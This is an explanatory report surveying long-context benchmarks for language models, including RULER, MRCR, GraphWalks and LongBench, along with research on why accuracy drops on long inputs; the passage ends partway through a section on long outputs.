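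The last two are question-answering tasks. One takes its questions from HotPotQA, a collection in which each answer depends on two passages. For example, one passage might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace, and the question is where the film's director was born. The rest of the input is other passages from the same collection. Mai and Attia explain that the tester adds more of these to lengthen the input, so the same question can be used in short and long tests. A program checks whether the answer contains the expected words.

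This design makes it easy to isolate the effect of length, but the questions are simple. The blogger nrehiew notes in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that good long test material is hard to find, so most tests pad an existing short task with text that is often irrelevant. RULER's other question-answering task uses SQuAD, a 2018 dataset that leading models have effectively mastered. A model may also know some of the answers from training and not need the passage.

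*BABILong*, from 2024, also pads its inputs but requires harder reasoning. It scatters the sentences of a simple story through long natural text. For example, the story might be "Mary picked up the apple", "Mary went to the garden" and "Mary went to the kitchen". To answer where the apple is, the model has to find all three sentences and put them in order. Other tasks require counting or simple deduction. Popular models of the time effectively used only 10% to 20% of their context, and their accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning became more complex.

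RULER scores have risen a great deal. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, collects older results in which only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba 1.5 Large stayed above 90 at 128,000 tokens, and GPT-4 scored 81.2. Nvidia's 3.5 Super now scores 81.0 at a million tokens, about eight times that length.

### MRCR: telling near-identical passages apart

The MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test removes most of the advantage of matching words. Google introduced it with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and OpenAI later published an open version. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks a model for many pieces of writing. Several requests are identical, such as "write a poem about tapirs", but each gets a different poem. In Mai and Attia's example, the final instruction is to return the second poem about tapirs with a random string of characters in front of it. All the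 poems requested this way are about tapirs, so the model also has to work out which came second.

An answer without the random string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the correct poem and computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. A perfect copy scores 1. If the poem has 400 characters and the model copies the first 300 and stops, the score is 600/700, or 0.86. The wrong poem can also earn a little credit for the strings of characters it happens to share with the right one. An average of 76 therefore doesn't mean that 76% of the answers were right.

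The test is much easier with fewer identical requests, and developers now usually report results for eight. A model that found all eight poems and returned one at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Google reported a score of 58.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with eight requests at up to 128,000 tokens, but its blog posts gave 91.5 at 128,000. *Long Context Benchmarks* suggests that the higher figure came from a version with four requests or an older version of the test.

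OpenAI published results by input length for GPT-5.2 and for GPT-5.4, which has a context window of about a million tokens.

| Input length (tokens) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000–8,000 | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| 8,000–16,000 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| 16,000–32,000 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| 256,000–512,000 | – | 57.5 |
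| 512,000–1,000,000 | – | 36.6 |

Up to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are never more than 2.3 points apart, and GPT-5.4 is slightly better overall. Beyond that, GPT-5.4 loses more than 20 points with each doubling. Averaged over all the lengths each model could handle, GPT-5.4 scores 79.5 and GPT-5.2 scores 89.6, but GPT-5.4's average is lower only because it includes the two hardest lengths, which GPT-5.2 did not attempt.

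The next table shows how scores near a million tokens changed over about nine months. OpenAI's figures are for the ranges just below each length.

| Model | Released | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | Source of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | – | 16.4 | Google |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10.8 | 18.5 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 45.4 | 24.5 | Context Arena |
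| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0 | 76.0 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 90.3 | 65.8 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3 | 36.6 | OpenAI |

The 2025 models did little better than picking a poem at random. Sonnet 4.5 scored higher at a million tokens than at 256,000, which makes sense if both scores are mostly luck. Opus 4.6 was the first model to do well at a million tokens, but the later Opus 4.7 reportedly scored lower. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's score rose from 77.0 to 84.9 at 128,000 tokens but stayed at 26.3 at a million.

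Small differences between developers' scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256,000 tokens: 77.0, 70.0 and 63.9. The testers gave the model different amounts of reasoning and averaged over different sets of inputs. A 13-point spread could easily reverse the order of two models with close scores, but it is too small to explain the gap of almost 40 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at a million tokens.

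### GraphWalks: following links through the whole window

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks with GPT-4.1 in 2025. The input is a list of links between nodes that fills the context window. Each node's name is a string of random-looking characters. A miniature version would be a1→b2, a1→c3, b2→d4, c3→d4, c3→e5.

One type of question is about a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. For example, the parents of d4 are b2 and c3. The other type requires a breadth-first search, which starts at one node and moves outward one step at a time. From a1, one step reaches b2 and c3, and two steps reach d4 and e5.

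Finding parents is like a needle test with several needles, because each link that ends in d4 contains the name "d4". The model can miss one and still find the others. In a breadth-first search, the names to look for in each step depend on the results of the previous step, so an early mistake carries forward. If every node links to three new ones, a question about nodes three steps away has 27 correct answers, and missing one link in the first step loses nine of them.

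The score is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the returned nodes that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct nodes that the model returned:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a question has 27 correct answers and a model returns 18 of them and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.67, so its F1 is 0.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives results for four models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5. The scores are F1 multiplied by 100.

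| Task and length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

At 256,000 tokens, the three Claude models score almost the same on the parents task. Mythos 5 missed one node in one problem in four of five runs, and made no mistakes in the fifth. But at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scores about 14 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the same task.

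Between the two lengths, Mythos 5 lost 2.5% of its score on parents and 13% on breadth-first search. GPT-5.5 lost 35% and 38%. The Claude results fit the idea that long inputs reduce accuracy most when one step depends on another. GPT-5.5 lost about as much on parents, the simpler task, so at a million tokens it seems to have trouble even finding individual links.

Comparisons between companies are less certain than comparisons between lengths. OpenAI produced GPT-5.5's scores itself, at a very high reasoning setting. Anthropic changed the test in two ways for its own models. When a node has no parents, the published version gives the correct answer, "none", a score of zero, while Anthropic gives it full marks. Anthropic also reworded the search question to ask for nodes exactly a given number of steps away, because a model could read the original as including closer nodes too. In the miniature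 graph, a model that read the two-step question that way would return four nodes instead of two and score 0.67, even though it had followed every link correctly. If OpenAI used the original version, part of the gap between the companies' scores comes from these changes.

Nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the scores on the million-token set through the company's public interface, because the problems are slightly longer than the million tokens it accepts.

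An F1 score can also be higher than the share of answers that are completely right. On DeepSearchQA, a test in which the model searches the web and compiles a list of answers, the same system card reports an F1 of 94.2 for Mythos 5, but only 87.0% of its lists were fully correct. GraphWalks scores have no such breakdown, so a score of 79 could mean that a fifth of the searches failed completely or that nearly all of them missed a few nodes. The second case would be worse for an audit that must not miss anything.

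### Questions about real documents

People rarely need to search long random strings, so other tests use real documents. LongBench v2 has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions about material that includes code repositories, structured data and long dialogues. The documents range from about 8,000 to 2 million words. A question of this kind might supply a contract with several amendments and ask which of four notice periods now applies to a particular supplier.

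Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists scores of 46.0% for GPT-4o and 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Subquadratic reported 68% for its Savant model in December 2026. Guessing gives 25%, so 68% corresponds to knowing about 57% of the answers and guessing the rest. The human score is a weak baseline because nobody can read a novel or a large codebase in 15 minutes.

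AA-LCR, a test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions. Each is about a set of real documents that together average around 100,000 tokens. A typical task would be to work out from several companies' annual reports whose costs grew fastest, when no single report contains the comparison. AA-LCR is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index of model intelligence, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

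Subquadratic published AA-LCR scores for its own model and four others: 84.5 for Savant, 84.2 for GPT-6 Luna, 82.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 81.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 72.3 for Gemini Hydrogen. The test has only 100 questions, so a score of 84 has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is too large to rank the first four models. A good score on AA-LCR also doesn't guarantee good results on related tasks. Savant had the highest AA-LCR score, but it scored 52.2 on Fin-RATE, a test of financial work over company filings, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.8. AA-LCR doesn't measure accuracy on longer inputs either, because its documents fill only about a tenth of a million-token window.

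Accuracy often falls much less with length on document questions than on synthetic tests. On LongBench Pro, a newer set of document tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. On MRCR, it scored 58.0 at up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4 at a million. The two tests cover different lengths and also require different things of the model. The answer to a question about a long report may depend on only two or three passages, and the report usually doesn't contain seven near-copies of them, as an MRCR input can. Documents of different lengths also come with different questions, so a test maker can't lengthen a real report and keep everything else the same, as RULER can. If the questions about short documents are harder, the effect of length will look smaller than it is.

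Accuracy can fall as steeply on realistic questions as on synthetic tests when the answer depends on most of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steep fall on CorpusQA, described in the first section, came on questions about whole collections of documents. How much of the input an answer needs seems to matter more than whether the text is natural or artificial. Accuracy should therefore be closer to the LongBench Pro result when a user wants one clause from a long contract, and fall more steeply when the user wants every inconsistency in a large archive.

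### A shared leaderboard and a change of test

Developers choose their own tests and settings, which makes it hard to compare their results. Mai and Attia built the leaderboard HELM Long Context to run ten models from five organizations under the same conditions. It uses five tasks: the two question-answering tasks from RULER, multiple-choice questions about English novels, summaries of novels, and MRCR. The novels come from ∞Bench, which replaces the names of main characters so that a model can't simply recall the book from training. A model may still recognize a famous plot.

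The leaderboard tested only part of each model's context window. The models had windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, but Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128,000 words, or about 170,000 tokens at the usual ratio, so that every model could take part. That is less than 2% of the largest advertised window.

Averaging the five tasks would also mix different measures. The score for a summary depends on the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. Two good summaries of a novel can share few words, so even an excellent one scores far below 100. A score of 30 could be good for a summary and very poor for multiple-choice questions.

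Anthropic has moved away from tests of this kind. The long-context section of its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only ProgramBench. In this test, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. A large set of automatic tests then compares how the two programs behave. The model worked in five episodes, each starting from the code left by the previous one, with up to a million tokens of fresh context.

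| Model | Tests passed after one episode | After five episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |

Anthropic uses ProgramBench because the tasks "closely align with practical downstream use cases" and the episodes cover a range of lengths up to the full window. These are fair reasons, and requiring a program to pass thousands of tests is a demanding check. But Anthropic doesn't report the scores by length, so readers can't tell whether the model makes more mistakes at 900,000 tokens than at 90,000. The model also chooses which files to read and can run its own code to find errors, so it depends less on recalling distant text exactly. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are 11 points apart on breadth-first search at a million tokens, but only 3 or 4 points apart on ProgramBench.

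Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, again used ProgramBench as its only long-context test. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the benchmark's tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. The setup had changed, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table. For the current model, the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page covers coding, research, computer use and office work. Some of this work requires long sessions, but none of the tests is devoted to long inputs. The published evidence for Anthropic's newest models therefore shows how well they do long tasks, but not how their accuracy changes as the input grows.

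### Beyond a million tokens

Few models accept more than a million tokens, and the results at those lengths come mainly from synthetic tests. In a much older test of this kind, *BABILong*, recurrent memory transformers processed inputs of up to 50 million tokens. These models read a text in segments and carry a small memory from one segment to the next. They had been fine-tuned for the test's tasks, so unlike a general-purpose model, they had already learned which kinds of facts to keep and which to discard.

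Savant's average of 92.6 on RULER at 4 million tokens is only slightly below what Gemini 1.5 Pro (94.4) and Jamba 1.5 Large (95.1) scored at 128,000. Subquadratic's announcement doesn't give scores for the thirteen individual tasks, which makes it hard to judge how strong the result is. Eight of the tasks are needle tests. If Savant had a perfect score on all eight, it would need to average only 80.8 on the other five, which include tracing, counting and answering questions, to reach 92.6. Twelve perfect scores and one of about 4 would also give that average. Savant's 68% on LongBench v2, whose longest documents have about 2 million words, is some evidence that it can do more than retrieve facts, but that score is also an average, and most of the documents are shorter.

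At 10 million tokens, the start-up Mirendil's coding model Fern 0.1 found a single needle in 100% of cases and scored 90% on multi-key retrieval, where the text contains many sentences of the same form. It scored only 45% on multi-hop questions, which require connecting one fact to another. These separate scores are more informative than their average of 78%, which obscures the low multi-hop score. If the scores carry over to code, a programmer could use Fern to locate a function in 10 million tokens, but could not rely on it to work out how changing that function would affect a program through two other files.

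## Why does accuracy fall as inputs grow?

Lengthening an input changes several things at once. The evidence may be farther from the question, more passages may resemble it, and the model's attention is spread over more tokens. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by varying one at a time. The position of the evidence, once the best-known cause, now matters much less than it did. Text that resembles the evidence does the most harm when a model has to find information. Researchers still disagree about whether length alone reduces accuracy.

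### The position of the evidence

In 2023, models were much better at using evidence from the start or end of an input than from the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions people had typed into Google, each given with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer, and a search system picked the others as the most relevant passages without it. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and kept the rest the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens of text.

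| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 |

With no passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, which was better than it did when the answer was in the middle of the passages. Given only the right passage, it scored 88.3%. A version with a window four times as large had almost the same accuracy at each position. Claude 1.3 was less accurate overall but much less sensitive to position, so the effect varied between models.

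Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models, again varying the position of the one document out of 20 that contained the answer. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3 8B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, a gap of 2 points is ten questions. Most of the accuracy curves still dip slightly in the middle. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The accuracy of DeepSeek's models varied less with position when they reasoned before answering.

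The newer test was probably easier, because Li and colleagues picked the other 19 documents at random rather than for their relevance to the question. Its inputs were also short by current standards. In *Context Rot*, Chroma's 2025 study of 18 models, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested longer inputs, up to each model's full window. They put a needle at 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. Finding one needle is an easy task, so position may still matter in harder ones.

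The U-shaped curve has two explanations. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces it to the design of the transformer. The first tokens can influence the last one by many routes, since every later token attends to them, and the most recent tokens influence it directly. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. In a small Qwen2 model, the dip in the middle was present before training and deepened over the first 100 training steps. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) traces the curve to the training tasks. Training on tasks that require recall from far back favored the start of the input, training on tasks that mostly require recent items favored the end, and training on both produced the U.

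Both explanations could be right, since training can strengthen or weaken a tendency that comes from the architecture. In an early attempt to weaken it, *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments, of about 128 tokens, at any point in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This considerably reduced the loss of accuracy in the middle. Chowdhury calls the curve "a structural inevitability", but the small gaps in recent large models suggest that scale and training can nearly remove it, at least on short inputs.

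### Questions that share no words with the evidence

NoLiMa, a needle test from 2025, prevents the model from finding the needle by matching words. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Twelve models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens did well on inputs of under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of them scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

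*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks, where the question and the evidence usually share words.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RULER | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
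| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, RULER | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

As inputs grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell by 11% on RULER and 53% on NoLiMa. Some of the NoLiMa loss seems to come from distances between tokens that were rare in training. STRING, which replaces those distances with more familiar ones, raised the model's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2 to 26.7. Larger models may lose much less.

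Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, so it doesn't test the effect of wording alone. To study wording more directly, they wrote eight needles for the same question, some close to its wording and others more loosely related. They measured the similarity with embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. On short inputs, the better models found even the least similar needles. As the filler grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the similar ones. The models could therefore connect the question with the needle, and stopped doing so reliably only when more text surrounded it.

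### How attention gets diluted

The softmax formula suggests why wording and length interact. Suppose that the evidence is a single token with attention score *s*\*, and that each of *n* other tokens scores lower by Δ, the evidence's lead. The evidence's share of the attention is

$$a^*=\frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*}+n\,e^{s^*-\Delta}}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

The evidence should have a large lead when the question repeats its words, and a smaller lead when the question is worded differently. The table uses illustrative leads of 12 and 9.

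| Other tokens | Share with a lead of 12 | Share with a lead of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99% | 89% |
| 32,000 | 84% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 0.8% |

With 1,000 other tokens, the smaller lead makes little difference. With 32,000, the evidence keeps most of the attention if it has the larger lead, but only a fifth if it has the smaller one. Chroma's results fit this pattern, as loosely related needles were easy to find in short inputs but hard to find in long ones.

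Near-copies of the evidence each draw far more weight than weak tokens do, because the evidence's lead over them is small. With a lead of 1, each near-copy gets 37% as much weight as the evidence. One near-copy reduces the evidence's share from 100% to 73%, three reduce it to 48%, and ten reduce it to 21%. If the evidence leads weak tokens by 12, about 60,000 of them together draw as much weight as one near-copy.

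Training can reduce the harm from weak tokens by increasing the lead. With a lead of 20, a million weak tokens take only 0.2% of the weight. Increasing the lead over a near-copy is much harder because its key closely resembles that of the evidence. This would help explain why the best models can find a single fact in a million tokens but make more mistakes on MRCR, where the input contains several passages that fit the same description. However, the calculation covers only one head, and a later layer can still determine which of two candidates fits the question if enough information about both has reached it.

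### Distractors

Chroma's study also tested near-copies, which it called distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. The four distractors described advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high school classmate, and advice the narrator had stopped believing in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Some distractors did more harm than others, and two appeared in wrong answers more often than the other two.

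When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident but wrong one. An accuracy score counts both as errors, but a user is more likely to notice a missing answer than a wrong one.

All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the filler's sentences into random order. The researchers had expected the opposite, since an inserted sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. They don't know why this happened. Softmax alone doesn't explain the improvement, because shuffling changes neither the words nor the number of tokens.

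In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, again because they often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chats did not give the dates of two events, although the dates were there. Reasoning before answering improved results with both versions, but a gap remained. The full history is longer, contains distractors and requires the model to search, so this test can't isolate the cause.

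Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the input length fixed and changed only the share of hard distractors. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with passages of 100 to 150 tokens. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that were on the question's topic but did not contain the answer. The rest of the filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences, such as "The grass is green".

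Most of the harm came from the first few hard distractors. With the repeated sentences as the rest of the filler, Qwen2.5 7B had already suffered 58% of its total accuracy loss on one set of questions when hard distractors made up 10% of the filler. If each distractor had done equal harm, the figure would have been 10%. Softmax predicts this pattern. In the paper's illustration, the evidence has a score of 9, a hard distractor 8 and an easy passage 1. Among 100 easy passages, the evidence gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with hard distractors cuts its share to 21%, and replacing all 100 cuts it to 3%.

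By the same arithmetic, removing half of the 100 hard distractors would raise the share only from 3% to 5%. Gao, Chen and Huang found that filtering had a large benefit of its own only when it removed nearly all the hard distractors. Otherwise, it helped mainly by shortening the input. Their softmax model doesn't explain why shortening helps, since easy passages take almost no weight and removing them should change little. Longer inputs may therefore reduce accuracy for some reason besides competition between passages.

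Irrelevant text also seems to reduce accuracy more when a question takes several steps. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) lengthened GPT-4.1's inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding passages from other questions. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that need one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotPotQA questions, which need two. If a two-passage question were just two independent lookups, and each became less accurate by the same proportion as single-passage questions did, accuracy would have fallen only to about 46%.

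But the experiment may overstate the difference. Dhara and Sheth kept up to 256 tokens around the answer, which might not include the other passage that a HotPotQA question depends on. Without that passage, the model could only guess which statement answered the question, and every added passage gave it more statements to choose from.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer inputs make models worse at solving problems even when they find all the evidence and nothing distracts them. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They took the problems from GSM8K (mathematics), MMLU (exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and a simple task of their own, which lists the values of 50 variables and asks for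 the sum of three.

Researchers first checked that the models could still find the evidence by asking them to recite the problem word for word. When essays were added as filler to bring the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler. But its accuracy in answering the problems dropped by 24.2%.

Essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy fell less but still substantially, by 48% for Llama on the sum of variables. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model now read the same words as in the short version, but the hidden tokens still counted toward position numbers, so the question was 30,000 positions away from the evidence. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in points, with 30,000 masked tokens.

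| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Change | Mistral 7B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

The smallest loss, 7.9 points, is still almost a quarter of Mistral's original score on that task.

Larger commercial models, which the researchers could test only with blank spaces, mostly lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still solved every sum and lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. A Claude model fell 67.6 points on MMLU, to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to choose an option at all. Two of Claude's four rows of results are also identical, which looks like a copying error, so its figures are weak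 evidence either way.

### Length or competition?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who led the 2023 study) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for retrieval. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a request for the river's code. Liu kept the input's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. This text was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing filler (more sentences about secret codes, with the noun drawn at random from a list of 51).

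With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With competing filler of the same length, it was only 11% to 21% accurate at 8,000 tokens and above. Three of the four other models, which had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, though Liu tested this only up to 4,000 tokens. The other model, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

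Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence in the eight heads that attended to it most. Depending on the model, this share was 51–77% in the very short inputs and fell to 17–31% with competing filler. The share explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while input length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss was close to zero until the share fell to about 35%, and then rose steeply. This is the best direct support so far for the dilution account, but it is a correlation, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether accuracy would follow.

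However, some of the competing filler contradicts the correct answer. Liu drew the nouns at random, so some sentences give the river a different code. An input of 32,000 tokens contains about 50 of these on average, and nothing in the text marks one code as the right one, so a careful human reader could not answer either. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no contradiction, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, so sentences about other nouns did very little harm. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one contradiction. The 11% to 21% result therefore shows what happens when a text contradicts itself, as a folder with several versions of a contract might, but not how well a model copes with many similar but consistent statements in a long input.

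Liu's objection to masking is more convincing. Masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on the retrieval task by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. If length were the problem, the visible filler should have done at least as much harm. Masking leaves an empty gap of thousands of positions, which never occurs in training, and distances that long are rare in training anyway. The masked results therefore seem to measure how badly a model handles an unfamiliar gap.

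Blank spaces turn out to be a poor neutral filler too. Liu tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers.

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

This weakens another of the 2025 experiments. Du and colleagues moved the evidence next to the question and put all the filler before both, to rule out distance as the cause. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. But the filler was blank spaces, and thousands of spaces in a row are also rare in ordinary text, so they may have caused the loss.

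Neither objection applies to the experiment with essays. The filler was ordinary, visible text, and the models solved fewer problems even though they could recite them almost perfectly. Liu has no comparable result, because the MMLU test with visible neutral text stops at about 4,000 tokens, where the loss was only 1.6 points. Essays contain far more meaning than random numbers or a repeated sentence, so they may distract a model from reasoning even though they don't resemble the evidence.

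The two accounts can both be true. In retrieval, the model only has to give the evidence more weight than anything else, and neutral text barely interferes with that. Solving a problem takes many more steps, each of which has to use the right tokens again, and long inputs do seem to interfere with this. Neither study shows how much of the harm comes from the number of tokens and how much from their content, and neither tested a leading 2026 model. The models in Liu's study had at most 3 billion parameters, apart from a 7B model in one comparison, and the large effects in the other study came from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

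### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can find the evidence but reasons badly when the input is long, one remedy is to separate the two steps. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant parts of the input, then started a new request containing only the copied text and the question. The table shows Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, with essays as filler.

| Filler (tokens) | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
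| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

Reciting the evidence raised accuracy by 5.6 points even without filler, so some of its benefit is unrelated to length. With 26,250 tokens of filler, the gain was 31.2 points. The model copied the evidence from the same long input it had failed to reason over, so most of its failures at that length were not failures to find the evidence. This result doesn't depend on masking or blank spaces, so it supports the paper's main claim better than the experiments designed to prove it.

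The gains were much smaller for a stronger model on a harder test. On RULER's two-passage questions, GPT-4o improved from 68.4 to 72.4 at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 at 128,000. On the single-passage questions, it scored 88.2 at 128,000 tokens with either method. The remedy also requires the model to recognize everything relevant before it starts to reason. If the copied text leaves out one of the two passages, the second request cannot recover it, and a distractor copied by mistake will look like evidence. The remedy works best when the evidence is short and easy to identify, and it would help little with tasks that depend on nearly all of the input.

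## Do long outputs stay accurate and coherent?

The leading models can write up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, in one response. Models are less likely to stop far too early than they were in 2024, but long stories still contradict themselves. Long chains of reasoning are more reliable, partly because a model can correct a mistake before it gives its answer.

A single long output can fail in at least five ways, and each needs its own measure.

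| Failure | Example | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping early | 2,000 words when the user asked for 10,000 | Actual length compared with requested length |
| Repetition | The same paragraph over and over | Share of repeated phrases |
| Drift from instructions | Chapter 80 lacks a keyword it should contain | A program checks each chapter |
| Self-contradiction | A character is 34 in chapter 2 and 41 a week later | Another model lists pairs of conflicting quotations |
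| Accumulated error | One wrong sum spoils every later total | Comparison with a known correct output |

Failing in one way can make a model look better in another. A story that stops after 1,000 words has few chances for contradictions, and a model can reach any length by repeating paragraphs.

### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

In 2024, models that could read 100,000 tokens rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire, and none wrote much more than 2,000.

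The cause was the fine-tuning data. A model sees very long documents in pretraining, but it learns how long its answers should be from the example answers in fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues took 180,000 such examples, removed every answer above a certain length, and trained GLM-4-9B on the rest.

| Longest answer allowed (words) | Share of examples kept | Longest answer the model wrote (words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
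| 500 | 72% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

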